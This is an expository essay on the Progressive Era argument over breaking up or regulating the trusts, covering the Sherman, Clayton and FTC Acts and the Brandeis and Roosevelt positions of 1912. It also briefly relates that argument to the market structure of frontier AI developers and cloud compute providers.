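# Breaking Up or Regulating Large Firms: The Progressive Era Dispute over Trusts and Its Bearing on Frontier AI

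## The trusts, the election of 1912 and the laws of 1914

Between 1890 and 1914 Americans argued about what the federal government should do with very large firms. Single companies dominated oil refining, sugar, tobacco and many other industries, and people then called nearly all of them trusts. One camp wanted to restore competition by breaking these companies up, or at least by stopping the practices that had built them. Another camp thought large firms were permanent and wanted a government agency to supervise them. The presidential candidates argued over the question in 1912. Two years later Congress passed two laws that, with later amendments, still shape American antitrust law, the law against monopolies and collusion.

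### From trust to holding company

The word "trust" first had a narrow legal meaning. According to the National Archives' *Sherman Anti-Trust Act (1890)*, stockholders in several companies transferred their shares to a single set of trustees and received certificates that entitled them to part of the joint earnings. Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's refining company, set the pattern. Ohio, like most states, forbade a corporation to own stock in other corporations, so on January 2, 1882, Standard's owners put the stock of all their companies into the hands of nine trustees. Every stockholder got 20 trust certificates for each share of Standard stock. The companies stayed separate on paper, but the trustees received all their profits, set the dividends and chose the directors. Whiskey and sugar producers formed trusts of their own in 1887.

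Ohio's attorney general sued, and in 1892 the state's supreme court ordered Standard Oil of Ohio to leave the trust. The ruling had little effect. Marc Winerman, a lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, recounts in *The Origins of the FTC* (2003) that New Jersey had begun in 1889 to let corporations own stock in other firms. Standard's owners moved their headquarters company there and rebuilt the combination as a holding company, a corporation that controls others by owning their stock. By 1899, according to the historian Richard White in *From Antimonopoly to Antitrust* (2023), New Jersey's generous laws had made the original legal form of the trust largely obsolete. In 1900 people still used the word "trust", but for any combination of formerly competing firms under one control, whatever its legal form.

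The economic historian Naomi Lamoreaux (2019), in *The Problem of Bigness*, traces the outrage against Standard Oil to the secret railroad discounts it used to force rivals to sell out and to the political influence its money could buy. She finds a real basis for both fears. Standard gave $250,000, for example, to the fund that helped defeat William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for president in 1896. Price was not the main complaint. During the 1870s Standard's share of American refining rose from about 4 percent to 90 percent, while the price of refined petroleum fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10.

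A wave of mergers followed. By Lamoreaux's count, about 1,800 firms disappeared between 1896 and 1904 into nearly 160 horizontal combinations, or mergers of firms in the same line of business. On a conservative estimate, about a third of the new companies started with more than 70 percent of their market and half with more than 40 percent, though few kept those shares for long. Consolidations that joined five or more firms at once rose from 6 in 1897 to 63 in 1899, then fell to 3 in 1904. United States Steel, which the banker J. P. Morgan put together in 1901, had a capitalization of $1.4 billion, or more than $25 billion in 2003 dollars.

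### The Sherman Act and the rule of reason

Congress had legislated against trusts before the wave began. The Sherman Act, which President Benjamin Harrison signed on July 2, 1890, passed the Senate 51 to 1 and the House 242 to 0. Section 1 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" among the states or with foreign nations. Section 2 makes it a crime to monopolize any part of that trade, or to attempt or conspire to do so. Offenders faced up to $5,000 in fines, a year in prison, or both. The government could also ask a court to stop a violation, and anyone injured by a violation could sue for three times the loss. Congress did not define "trust," "combination" or "monopoly."

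So judges had to work out what the Act covered, and for more than a decade they applied it to loose combinations but mostly not to tight ones. In 1895 the Supreme Court let the sugar trust keep four Pennsylvania plants it had bought, although the trust held 98 percent of the national market. The justices reasoned that the Constitution gave Congress power only over commerce, and that manufacturing was not commerce. But in 1897 and 1899 the Court struck down price-fixing agreements among railroads and among pipe makers. Price-fixing was therefore illegal, while outright mergers seemed to be safe. Winerman suggests that this may have driven some firms to merge, and the pipe makers did merge after they lost their case. The Court first applied the Act to a merger in 1904, when it dissolved Northern Securities, a Morgan holding company that controlled two competing railroads. Even then, four of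 the nine justices thought the Act did not apply.

The larger change came with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey et al. v. The United States* (1911). In 1897 the Court had written that the Sherman Act forbade "all" contracts in restraint of trade. In *Standard Oil*, eight justices agreed that courts must read the Act in the light of reason. Under this "rule of reason" the Act forbids only unreasonable or undue restraints of trade, and judges decide case by case which restraints those are.

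The new test for a giant company had two steps. Gathering so many corporations and so much capital under one owner raised a presumption that the owner meant to dominate the industry. Evidence of conduct could then make the presumption conclusive. In Standard's case, the evidence included that it had taken over the means of transporting oil and had divided the country into marketing districts, each assigned to a single subsidiary. Size alone was not illegal. Price-fixing among independent firms remained illegal without this inquiry.

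Some later scholars, above all Robert Bork, read the rule of reason as a test of harm to consumers. Lamoreaux calls that a misreading, because the Court never tried to measure consumers' losses and focused on what Standard had done to competitors. The opinion supports her on the evidence used against Standard, but it is less clear about the purpose of the law, since the justices also counted higher prices among the evils that the Act addressed.

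In choosing a remedy, the Court wrote that an order not to repeat the illegal acts would ordinarily be enough. Such an order is a conduct remedy, also called a behavioral remedy, which leaves a firm whole but tells it what it must or must not do. Here, however, the combination was itself the violation, so the Court also upheld a breakup. A breakup, also called dissolution or divestiture, is an order that divides a firm or makes it sell a part, so that the parts have separate owners. The Court gave Standard six months to comply, where the lower court had allowed thirty days. The separation was limited at first because the New Jersey company distributed its subsidiaries' stock to its own shareholders, so the same people owned all the pieces. Two weeks later the Court applied the same rule to American Tobacco.

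Business took the news calmly, and stock prices rose. Bryan said that the trusts had won, and asked when a court had ever read a law against murder as a law against only "undue murder." Many observers found the new rule "weasley," as Lamoreaux (2024) puts it in the interview *Are Past Anti-Trust Approaches Appropriate Today?* They could not see how any trust could be reasonable, and they pressed Congress to do something more definite.

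### The four candidates of 1912

Critics of monopoly had divided well before the 1912 campaign. White describes one group that still hoped to break up monopolies through laws and courts, and another that accepted monopoly as inevitable and wanted it under public control. A third group, led by academic economists, preferred to judge each trust by its economic effects. Each of these views had a candidate in 1912, and public control had two.

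Woodrow Wilson, the Democratic governor of New Jersey, wanted to restore competition through a program he named the New Freedom. In *Woodrow Wilson's Progressive Program* (1912), he called private monopoly "indefensible and intolerable" and asked for statutes against the unfair methods by which the trusts had grown. He did not object to firms that beat their rivals fairly. In its platform, the Democratic Party (1912) went further and proposed to prevent holding companies and to stop any one corporation from controlling enough of an industry to threaten competition. Wilson resisted forced dissolutions during the campaign because he expected the market to undo past growth once the misconduct stopped. His adviser Louis Brandeis, a lawyer, supplied much of the reasoning, including the claim that giant firms were not efficient.

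Theodore Roosevelt, president from 1901 to 1909, had lost the Republican nomination and ran for the new Progressive Party. His New Nationalism would have kept large firms and placed them under the continuing supervision of an expert commission. Roosevelt was known as a "trustbuster," and his administration had brought 45 antitrust cases to his predecessor's three, but he had never thought much of the law he was enforcing. *The Progressive Platform, 1912* called some concentration "both inevitable and necessary" and proposed a permanent federal commission to supervise industrial corporations, as the Interstate Commerce Commission already did with railroads. Firms that accepted its orders in good faith would have been shielded from antitrust suits, and Roosevelt kept price control in reserve. In *Theodore Roosevelt, Acceptance Speech*, he also promised to keep and strengthen the antitrust law.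 His party was less sure on that point. A plank to strengthen the Sherman Act was read out at the convention, was missing from the text sent to the press, and returned in December, after the election.

William Howard Taft, the sitting Republican president, wanted the courts to deal with the trusts case by case. He had been a federal judge, and he believed that the rule of reason rested on old common law so clear that judges would need no discretion to apply it. His administration brought about 20 antitrust cases a year, compared with fewer than six under Roosevelt, though these counts include some parallel civil and criminal suits. Of the three leading candidates, he was the most willing to break up existing firms, and he called the Standard Oil decision a "signal for the voluntary breaking up" of illegal combinations. In the text that Teaching American History publishes as *Letter Accepting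 the Republican Nomination*, Taft said his party's enforcement had made would-be monopolists content with "legitimate expansion." The Republican Party (1912) nonetheless asked in its platform for a law defining specific offenses and for a federal trade commission.

Eugene Debs, the Socialist candidate, wanted public ownership. The Socialist Party (1912) declared that capitalism had "outgrown its historical function" and that a plutocracy had gained control of the country's industrial equipment. The reference entry *Progressive Party Documents* summarizes the party's remedy as government ownership of the big corporations under democratic control.

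Only 42 percent of voters chose Wilson, but that was enough for a lopsided majority of the electors, since Roosevelt got 27 percent, Taft 23 and Debs 6. These figures are weak evidence of what voters thought about trusts. Winerman points out that Roosevelt probably lost votes by leaving the Republicans and by seeking what looked like a third term, and that many of his supporters liked him and his other policies more than his plan for the trusts.

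### The laws of 1914

In office Wilson at first followed his campaign plan. The House took up a bill, named for Representative Henry Clayton, that would have defined the forbidden practices precisely and attached criminal penalties to them, but the definitions proved difficult. After meeting with Brandeis and three future commissioners, the most important of whom was the lawyer George Rublee, Wilson backed a second bill. It would create a commission with power to order firms to stop "unfair methods of competition," a phrase its supporters valued for its flexibility. This was a sharp change from 1912, when Wilson had said he did not want "a smug lot of experts" in Washington to "play providence" to him.

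The Senate passed the Federal Trade Commission Act by 43 votes to 5 on September 8, 1914, according to the encyclopedia entry *Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914*, and the House agreed two days later. Wilson signed it on September 26, and the FTC opened on March 16, 1915. It replaced the Bureau of Corporations, which Roosevelt had obtained in 1903 and which could only investigate and publicize. As Gordon notes in *Federal Trade Commission Act 38 Stat. 717 (1914)*, the act created no criminal offenses and did not cover banks or common carriers (railroads and other firms that transport goods for the public). Until 1938, if a firm ignored an order, the commission could only ask a court for an injunction.

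The Clayton Act, passed the same year, forbids mergers between competitors whose effect would be "substantially to lessen competition" or to tend toward monopoly. It also lists practices that Congress considered unfair, including discriminatory pricing and contracts that bar a customer from dealing with the seller's competitors. The act gave labor unions, which employers had sued under the Sherman Act, some exemption from antitrust law.

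The laws of 1914 gave each of the three leading candidates part of what he wanted. Wilson's list of forbidden practices survived in the Clayton Act. Roosevelt got a permanent commission with a broad mandate, but it lacked the two powers that distinguished his plan, which were to fix prices and to protect firms from prosecution under the Sherman Act. The courts, which Taft had trusted, kept the rule of reason and the power to review the commission's orders. Congress adopted none of Debs's program of public ownership. Neither the Clayton Act nor the act that created the commission limited the size of firms. In Lamoreaux's account, a firm could still grow as large as innovation would carry it but could no longer reach a monopoly by buying out all its competitors, and the commission's hard task was to tell efficient conduct from exclusion.

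### The question about AI firms

Lamoreaux wrote in 2019 that Google and Amazon were raising much the same fears as Standard Oil had. Both companies are now prominent in artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. They need compute, the specialized chips and data centers used to train and operate AI models. Cloud providers rent out compute, and the largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so Google is in both groups. The old dispute now extends to whether governments should break up these companies, regulate them through a commission while they stay large, or do neither. Another question is whether remedies that Americans devised for oil, tobacco and railroads fit an industry in which a few developers depend on a few owners of computing power.

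## The argument for breaking up the trusts

Brandeis and Wilson made the case against the trusts in articles and speeches between 1911 and 1914. Brandeis had spent years fighting a railroad monopoly in New England. He wrote for Collier's Weekly during the 1912 campaign and for Harper's Weekly after it, and his Harper's articles became the book *Other People's Money* (1914). Wilson's campaign speeches became *The New Freedom* (1913). Neither man set out a formal argument, but their case rests on four premises:

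1. Finance and unfair practices, not efficiency, built most of the trusts.
2. A firm can be too large for anyone to run well.
3. Private power on the scale of the trusts corrupts politics.
4. Rules against unfair methods can keep competition alive.

From these claims, supporters of breaking up the trusts concluded that the government should restore competition. The claims about efficiency mattered because Roosevelt's supporters warned that breakups would deprive the country of the benefits of large-scale production. The claim about politics would be an argument against giant firms even if they produced goods cheaply.

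### 1. Finance and unfair practices built most trusts

Brandeis gave most of his evidence in *Trusts and Efficiency* (1912), which Collier's Weekly published about seven weeks before the presidential election. He claimed that no prominent American trust was formed out of a desire for efficiency or owed its profits mainly to efficiency. The trusts made money, he wrote, because they controlled their markets and could set prices.

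Steel was Brandeis's main example. Andrew Carnegie could make steel for several dollars a ton less than any rival, and he was rumored on Wall Street to be planning a mill that might cut the cost of steel tubes by $10 a ton. J. P. Morgan's bank had recently combined seventeen tube mills worth $19 million, issued $80 million of securities against them and kept $20 million of those as its fee. In 1901 the organizers of United States Steel bought Carnegie's company with securities worth about $447 million, a deal whose real object, according to a congressional committee, was "the retirement of a man." The head of the federal Bureau of Corporations, Herbert Knox Smith, generously estimated the company's tangible assets at about $198 million. Brandeis called the difference, roughly $250 million, a bribe to get the most efficient producer out of the industry.

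That figure probably overstates the bribe. A company that makes steel more cheaply than its rivals is worth more than its physical assets, so part of the premium may have been a fair price for Carnegie's efficiency. But Smith concluded that the organizers paid what they did largely because they feared competition.

Wilson gave the same account in *Monopoly, or Opportunity?*, a chapter of *The New Freedom*, and explained why owners wanted to sell. A promoter could offer a factory owner several times what a competitor would pay, because the new combination expected to charge prices that nobody could undercut. The promoter also took a large fee, and customers paid for both the buyout and the fee through higher prices.

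Brandeis found another case in railroad finance. In *A Curse of Bigness* (1913) he traced how the Union Pacific and its auxiliary lines used the proceeds of about $375 million of securities issued over fourteen years. Improvements to the railroad required only about $13 million of this, since earnings covered nearly all their remaining cost. The rest, apart from what refinanced old debt, was available to buy stocks and bonds in other companies, mostly railroads. One purchase, of Southern Pacific stock, was illegal. The bankers collected two commissions when the Union Pacific bought the stock and two more when the Supreme Court made it sell.

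On profits, Brandeis relied on Smith's investigations of oil and tobacco. Smith found that Standard Oil's advantage in refining costs and yields was probably no more than a quarter of a cent a gallon, and at most half a cent. In 1908, the tobacco trust earned 4 percent on its cigar business, where it controlled about an eighth of the market, and 103.5 percent on its smoking tobacco subsidiaries, where it controlled three-quarters. The same managers ran both, so Brandeis inferred that control of the market, not skill, explained the gap. The comparison is suggestive, but workers still rolled most cigars by hand, so a large company had less to gain from its size in that trade. The trust's response to the tobacco tax cuts of 1901 and 1902 is better evidence for his inference. It left its prices unchanged and kept almost the whole reduction.

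Later research mostly supports Brandeis on oil. Lamoreaux cites the economists Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein, who found that Standard's rapid rise owed more to railroad rebates than to any early advantage in efficiency. A refinery with far less capacity than Standard's could reach its lowest costs. The historian Alfred Chandler argued that Standard did achieve economies of scale in refining and pipelines, but most of the advances he described came after the company became dominant.

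Meatpacking fits the premise badly. In the 1870s railroads carried live cattle east for local slaughter, which wasted freight on parts of the animal that nobody could sell. Gustavus Swift worked with an engineer on a refrigerated railroad car, bought rights to cut ice on the Great Lakes and built a chain of ice stations along the one eastern railroad that would carry his cars. Only companies that copied his system could compete with his prices. By 1887 Swift and three others supplied about 85 percent of the dressed beef that crossed state lines. These companies grew by innovation, although they later fixed prices together.

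Crane (2015), in *All I Really Need to Know About Antitrust I Learned in 1912*, quotes Roosevelt's claim that business could not return to the practices of sixty years earlier unless the country also abolished steam, electricity and big cities. Wilson agreed that large-scale business was natural and probably desirable, but he denied that trusts had grown naturally. "I am for big business, and I am against the trusts," he said. On that view, Swift's company was acceptable until it began to collude. Roosevelt's point about modern technology therefore does not refute Wilson's position, but applying that position requires finding out how each large firm grew.

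### 2. A firm can be too large to be run well

Brandeis called the general problem "bigness", meaning size that is harmful in itself, economically or politically, even without proven market power (the ability to hold prices above, or quality below, what competition would allow). He distinguished the two in a 1912 article on New England's railroads, which Strum (1995) reprints in *Brandeis on Democracy*. He wrote that a business could be too big to be efficient without being a monopoly, and vice versa.

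Louis Brandeis argued that each line of business has a "unit of greatest efficiency", a size beyond which the drawbacks of growth outweigh the advantages. Nobody can calculate this size in advance, because it differs between industries, between firms in one industry and for the same firm at different times. He thought the main drawback was that a chief executive can weigh only so many decisions, a limit that good organization can stretch but not remove. The New Haven Railroad, which he fought for nine years, had bought steamships, trolleys and other railroads across New England, and almost every one of them raised local problems that only the same few executives could settle.

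Wilson agreed that a company could grow too large to be efficient, but he added a cause of inefficiency that has little to do with size. The trusts had bought bad plants along with good ones and had to earn a return on inflated stock.

Market shares are the best quantitative evidence for this premise. U.S. Steel made 65.7 percent of the country's steel ingots and castings in 1901 and 54.3 percent in 1910, although it had bought several competitors in between. The sugar trust refined 90 percent of the nation's sugar in 1892. Twenty years later it refined 42 percent, or 62 percent including the companies in which it held stock. Brandeis also listed combinations that had never won control of their markets and whose common stock was nearly worthless, among them trusts in leather, paper and Atlantic shipping. He reasoned that these trusts should have beaten their smaller rivals if size brought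 efficiency.

The objection from economies of scale came from several directions. Charles Van Hise, the president of the University of Wisconsin, held that concentration made industry more efficient and that government commissions should supervise the result. He and Brandeis both spoke at the Economic Club of New York four days before the election, at a meeting entitled *The Regulation of Competition Versus The Regulation of Monopoly*. From the left, the socialist editor Daniel De Leon granted in *Brandeis and Efficiency* (DeLeon, 1912) that efficiency does not rise indefinitely with size, but he called this half of the truth. He thought the question was whether industry could be as efficient as progress demanded without being large. Some opponents of monopoly had also changed their position. The economist John Bates Clark still looked to independent producers to protect the public, but by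 1912, as White notes, he no longer clearly meant small ones.

Brandeis replied that his critics had posed a false choice. In *Trusts and the Export Trade* (1912) he wrote that every competitive line of American business already had firms large enough to be as efficient as possible. His logic is sound. Economies of scale can justify a large firm, but they justify a monopoly only where one firm can supply the whole market at lower total cost than two or more firms could, which economists call a natural monopoly. Wilson accepted that railroads were natural monopolies but denied that steel or tobacco was. According to the Benton Institute's *Brandeis, Competition, and Sectorial Regulation*, Brandeis accepted rate-setting for transportation and similar public services but opposed it for ordinary industry.

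His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. A falling market share need not mean high costs. Lamoreaux finds that when the new combinations tried to raise prices, other firms entered and took business from them. This could happen to an efficient company too. James Garfield, Roosevelt's former secretary of the interior, also noted that U.S. Steel's competitors were gaining strength, but he was arguing that the company had not used the dishonest methods of the oil and tobacco trusts. The New Haven is not clear evidence either, since investigators found accounting fraud there as well as sprawl.

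The evidence over longer periods is mixed. Shaw Livermore followed 136 large mergers through 1932, and Lamoreaux reports that 37 percent failed completely while 44 percent succeeded. Two-thirds of the hundred largest firms of 1903 had closed or lost ground within two decades. But more than 90 percent of the hundred largest firms of 1919 maintained or increased the real value of their assets over the next half century. By 1919, the survivors had bought suppliers and distributors, built brands and opened research laboratories. Brandeis was right about many combinations of his day, but he was wrong if he meant that giant firms would always outgrow their managers.

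The historian Thomas McCraw made the best-known modern attack on Brandeis's economics in *Prophets of Regulation* (1984), portraying him as too rigid to accept that giant firms could be efficient and could benefit consumers. The law professor Tim Wu replies in a footnote to *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) that McCraw confused price-fixing among rivals with a producer setting the retail price of its own brand, which Brandeis defended in *Competition That Kills*. The distinction is real, but it does not answer McCraw's main criticism, which concerns efficiency. Fixed retail prices also protect small shops from cheaper competitors at the buyer's expense, which rather supports McCraw's portrait. Wu concedes that the small businesses Brandeis praised were often his clients.

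### 3. Private power on this scale corrupts politics

In 1911 Brandeis said that a corporation, efficient or not, might be "too large to be tolerated among the people who desire to be free." This part of his case does not depend on costs or prices, and the threat to freedom he had in mind went beyond bribery.

Part of the argument concerned workers. In a February 1912 address that Strum reprints, Brandeis calculated that a common laborer in the steel industry who worked twelve hours a day, 365 days a year, would still earn $1.50 less than a family of five needed for bare subsistence. U.S. Steel broke strikes, spied on its employees and could withdraw a pension from anyone it thought disloyal. Brandeis doubted that people who lived under such control at work could remain free citizens for long. He said that either political liberty would die out or the country would have to restore "industrial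 liberty".

He also thought that a large enough company could put itself beyond the law. Massachusetts barred the New Haven railroad from issuing stock without the state's consent, issuing more bonds than stock, buying steamship lines or merging with other companies. By his account, the railroad did all four and successfully claimed rights under another state's law. In 1913 the Interstate Commerce Commission reported that the campaign to build the monopoly had involved corrupting government and trying to control public opinion.

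Wilson worried most about the links between companies. The 24 men who controlled U.S. Steel, he said, were officers or directors of 55 percent of the nation's railroads, measured by value. Much the same group controlled raw materials and credit. He did not suspect a plot, and he thought the federal government could handle any single combination, but that even it might come to fear a network of shared directors that appeared in no corporate charter. Dividing one company would not have broken up that network, so Wilson wanted the law to separate the connected interests.

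Wilson and Brandeis expected the supervised firms to end up controlling their supervisors. Roosevelt accepted that the danger was real but trusted his proposed commission to contain it. Wilson replied in *Benevolence, or Justice?* by pointing to George W. Perkins, an organizer of the steel and harvester trusts and one of Roosevelt's most prominent backers.

The argument for breaking up the trusts has two further difficulties. First, small producers can have political power too. When cheap midwestern beef undercut western cattle, ranchers, with support from local butchers, got Congress to investigate the packers. Second, a government can restrict corporate political money directly, without breaking up firms. In 1907 Congress barred corporations from contributing to campaigns for national office, and nineteen states had passed similar laws by the end of 1908. But such laws do nothing about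 a company that defies a state or dominates its workers.

### 4. Rules against unfair methods can keep competition alive

Wilson blamed "illicit" competition for letting the big crush the little, though many people told him free competition had done it. In his account, a new firm has to start in one place. The trust sells below cost there, makes up the loss from its profits elsewhere, and repeats this wherever a rival appears. It can also cut off the newcomer's credit and raw materials, or punish shops that stock the newcomer's goods. Wilson thought any competent lawyer could draft statutes against these practices. He also said the few companies controlling raw materials should have to sell to everyone on the same terms.

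Brandeis drew up a similar list in *The Solution of the Trust Problem* (1913), adding espionage, railroad rebates and sham independent companies that a trust secretly owned. He wrote that experience had shown that only agreements and attempts to crush rivals suppress competition, never the greater efficiency of one firm.

"Never" is too strong, given his own evidence on steel. An industry official testified that Carnegie, left alone, would have dominated the world's steel business, and Perkins testified that Carnegie would by then have owned most of the American industry. Both men had reason to exaggerate the threat, since it justified the merger. But if they were right, fair competition would also have produced a giant, though one that sold cheaper steel, and Wilson's rules would not have stopped it.

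The rules are also hard to apply. After 1914 the new Federal Trade Commission accused the meatpackers of using their hold on every stage of the business to monopolize it. Richard Aduddell and Louis Cain reviewed the charges decades later and concluded that many could be neither proved nor disproved, although the commission had enough evidence to recommend prosecution. Buying a stockyard could both lower a packer's costs and shut out its rivals. The Bureau of Corporations had argued in 1905 that selling below cost was unlikely to be profitable in meatpacking because of how that market worked.

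Roosevelt wrote in 1911 that no change to the principle of the antitrust law could "meet the whole situation". Looking back on his own lawsuits, he valued them mainly for teaching the heads of the trusts that they were subject to the law.

### "Regulate competition" and "break up"

Brandeis called his policy the "regulation of competition", and breaking up big companies, the goal people often associate with him, was only one part of it. Rules of competition govern how every firm treats its rivals from day to day, while a breakup happens once, to a particular firm, after a court has found that it broke the law.

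In his 1913 program, Brandeis asked Congress to name the forbidden practices, make the courts more effective and create a federal board to assist them. He included breakups in the proposal on the courts. He wanted a "real disintegration" of the trusts that had suppressed competition, which was more than the Standard Oil decree had at first achieved. Roosevelt took the weakness of that decree as a reason to give up on dissolution. He wrote privately that he could see no good in forty companies that would remain under the same control.

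Brandeis did not propose a limit on size. He supported bills under which a firm could grow as large as it liked by its own efforts. If it grew by combining with competitors in restraint of trade, it would have to prove that the combination was reasonable, and a court would presume it unreasonable once the firm controlled more than 30 percent of the country's business. This is in tension with his remarks about firms too large for a free people, because a giant that grew fairly would be lawful under the bills but might still be dangerous. He never quite resolved the tension in these texts. He wrote that if monopoly ever proved desirable in some industry, the public should own it.

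For railroads, he did want a fixed rule about ownership. He proposed that no railroad should own stock in a company whose products it carried, and that no such company should hold an important stake in a railroad. Today this would count as structural separation, a rule that bars one firm from owning two stages of a supply chain. Unlike a breakup order, it does not require proof that a particular firm has misbehaved.

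### The modern revival

Brandeis joined the Supreme Court in 1916. *The Antitrust Curse of Bigness* (Orbach and Campbell Rebling 2012) traces how he and Justice William Douglas wrote the distrust of size into early antitrust cases. Economists later turned this distrust into a concern with relative size, or market share. In the late 1930s antitrust officials began to treat bigness itself as the offense, and courts imposed remedies on firms they had not found guilty of anticompetitive conduct. Lamoreaux argues that this provoked the Chicago School, a group of economists and lawyers who wanted courts to ask whether a firm's market power had harmed consumers. They prevailed in the courts after the economy deteriorated in the 1970s.

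The "New Brandeisians" want to undo that change. Their best-known members are Wu and Lina Khan, a legal scholar who criticized Amazon in a widely read 2017 article and chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025. They accuse companies such as Google and Amazon of using plainly anticompetitive practices to block rivals and then manipulating the political system to get away with it. They think a test based on harm to consumers misses most of this. Wu starts from a political premise he finds in Brandeis, that concentrated power in any form is dangerous. He also reads Brandeis as holding that the economy should give people room to develop their abilities as well as cheap goods.

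Their critics repeat the objection of 1912. *Platforms Are the New Organizational Paradigm* (2023), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that Brandeis and his allies tried to stop the large corporation in its infancy and failed because its benefits were too great. That is unfair to the Brandeis of 1912, who said repeatedly that he was not choosing small firms over large ones, but it fits his later reputation better. Lamoreaux falls between the two sides. She shares the New Brandeisians' concern about how dominant firms treat competitors, but wants the law to focus on that conduct so that it does not punish companies for growing through innovation.

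## The argument for keeping large firms and regulating them

Theodore Roosevelt presented the rival program, the New Nationalism, in a speech at Osawatomie, Kansas, on August 31, 1910. Most of the speech concerned the hold of special interests on government, and only a few paragraphs dealt with industrial combinations (White House, *From the Archives*, 2011). He filled in the plan over the next two years. Herbert Croly, a journalist, had already worked out much of the theory in *The Promise of American Life* (1909). Van Hise (1912) gave the most detailed version in *Concentration and Control*, which he hurried into print for the campaign.

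Their case rests on four claims. Large scale makes industry efficient, and no law can reverse it. Lawsuits are a slow and destructive way to govern industry. The law should judge firms by their conduct, whatever their size. And an expert commission can supervise the firms that remain. The last claim matters most, because someone who accepts the other three might still think it dangerous to leave large firms intact if nobody can control them.

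### Large firms are efficient and permanent

At Osawatomie, Roosevelt said that combinations came from "an imperative economic law which cannot be repealed by political legislation." He offered no evidence for the law, but Van Hise did. Shipping a bushel of wheat from Chicago to New York cost between 48 and 96 cents in 1864 and less than 10 cents in 1902. Once freight cost less than the savings from making goods in bulk, a large distant factory could undersell the local mill. Those savings came from handling materials in quantity, using a separate machine for each process and dividing the labor. A company could save more by running several stages of production itself. When a blast furnace stood apart from the steelworks, the iron cooled and workers had to remelt it, and the steel then cooled and they had to reheat it before rolling it into rails.

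These are mostly savings within one plant or between adjacent plants. U.S. Steel owned many plants, and the example does not show that a company needed half the country's output to achieve them. Croly argued that large corporations had broader advantages. They had plenty of capital, gave able managers room to work, and held ore, coal and city rail terminals that nobody could duplicate. He admitted that letting them keep these advantages amounted to discrimination in their favor, but he accepted it and thought the government should let a small competitor fail if it could not survive by its own efforts.

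Van Hise's argument that large firms were permanent was stronger than his argument that they were efficient. Some reformers wanted to stop any company from making more than a tenth of the total supply of a product. He replied that the ten or more remaining companies would still cooperate on prices, openly or secretly, as companies in many industries already did. The public would lose the economies of scale without gaining competition. This argument assumes that the government could not enforce the existing ban on price-fixing, and the enforcement record up to 1912 gave him some reason to think so.

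Roosevelt also argued that breaking up a company that had done nothing wrong would deprive the country of good weapons for international competition. He made this argument in *The Trusts, the People, and the Square Deal* (1911), his reply to the government's suit against U.S. Steel.

### Lawsuits settle too little

Roosevelt had a personal stake in that suit. The Taft administration wanted to dissolve the company partly because of its 1907 purchase of a competitor, the Tennessee Coal and Iron Company, which Roosevelt had allowed as president. He insisted that the company's officers had told him the truth.

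Roosevelt's general complaint was that a series of lawsuits could never amount to a policy. James Garfield, his former interior secretary, wrote to him that a court can only find a particular transaction legal or illegal. After years of litigation, companies would still have no rule for the next transaction, and their lawyers would invent new devices that each needed a new test. Roosevelt wanted the government to tell an honest company in advance what it could do. He also thought the suits were ineffective against guilty companies. The settlement in the tobacco case left the successor companies largely under the control of the same 29 defendants. Roosevelt wrote that the trust had merely had to "change its clothes".

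Taft's own attorney general, George Wickersham, supplied some of the best support for this view. Van Hise quotes him admitting that dividing American Tobacco was an economic problem, and that neither the courts nor the Justice Department was equipped for such work except in unusual cases. The court could divide American Tobacco because the Bureau of Corporations had already investigated the industry.

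That is a good reason to give judges expert help, which Brandeis also wanted, but a weaker reason to replace them. A weak decree also does not show that breakups cannot work, since a court could write a stricter one. Roosevelt partly conceded this. He wanted trusts that had behaved like American Tobacco dissolved completely, and he would have let the parts recombine only on a commission's terms and never under the original offenders.

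### Good trusts and bad trusts

Roosevelt wrote that size made a corporation a potential menace, which justified strict supervision, but that the government should punish only actual misconduct. He compared the policy to building levees along the Mississippi instead of trying to dam it. People summed up his position as a distinction between good trusts and bad ones.

Roosevelt considered Standard Oil and American Tobacco bad trusts. Letters in the tobacco case showed company officials discussing how to cause a strike in a rival's factory. His main example of a good trust was U.S. Steel. Garfield, who had found no dishonest competition there, said the company had never refused him information. Roosevelt added that its market share had kept falling even after it bought Tennessee Coal and Iron. Brandeis took the decline as a sign of inefficiency, but Roosevelt thought it showed that the company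 was becoming less of a monopoly.

The decline also fits a less flattering explanation, that U.S. Steel kept prices high and so let its rivals grow. Elbert Gary, the head of the company, described something close to this when he testified to a House committee in June 1911. After the financial panic of 1907, he had invited the leading steelmakers to a series of dinners where, he said, they discussed how to keep prices steady without making any agreement to do so. His company sold rails for $28 a ton at home and sometimes for $26 abroad. Van Hise reports that it earned 12 percent a year on its actual investment from 1901 to 1910, which he considered excessive.

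A company can therefore treat its customers badly even if it treats its rivals well, and in 1911 Roosevelt judged companies mainly by how they treated rivals. He broadened this test the following year in his *Acceptance Speech* to the Progressive convention, where Roosevelt (1912) listed artificial price increases and artificial limits on output among the wrongs the government should punish. U.S. Steel might not have counted as a good trust under that standard.

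### The proposed commission

Roosevelt took as models the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, and the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks. The commission started in 1887 as little more than an adviser. In 1906 Congress let it set maximum rates, and in 1910 Congress let it suspend rate increases.

Van Hise preferred the version his state, Wisconsin, had adopted in 1905. A shipper could complain at no cost, and the senator behind the law wanted a postcard to be enough. If the state commission found a rate unreasonable, it ordered a new one. A railroad could appeal, but it had to prove the order unreasonable, and it could not surprise the commission in court with evidence it had held back. Van Hise also pointed to the pure food laws. Competition had failed to keep adulterated food off the market, so nearly every state had appointed officials to inspect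 food.

The proposed federal commission would have brought this kind of supervision to manufacturing. Its supporters agreed on two main powers:

- **Publicity.** The commission could examine a company's books and publish what the public needed to know. Roosevelt also wanted it to stop "stock watering", the sale of stock worth more on paper than the assets behind it.
- **Practices.** The commission would act against unfair methods of competition. Van Hise wanted the law to prohibit them in general terms and leave the list to the commission, because companies would find gaps in any list that Congress wrote.

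Roosevelt also wanted the government to punish the individuals responsible, as it did when a bank official broke the law, and he expected federal control to eventually reach wages and hours. He did agree with Brandeis that the law should forbid common ownership of railroads and industrial companies.

Supporters of regulation disagreed about price control. Roosevelt wanted it available for extreme cases, while the Progressive Party left it out of its platform. Van Hise also left it out of his minimum program because he knew it would divide people, but he thought it would come sooner or later. He expected companies to raise prices if the law let them cooperate, and he did not believe that publicity would shame them into stopping.

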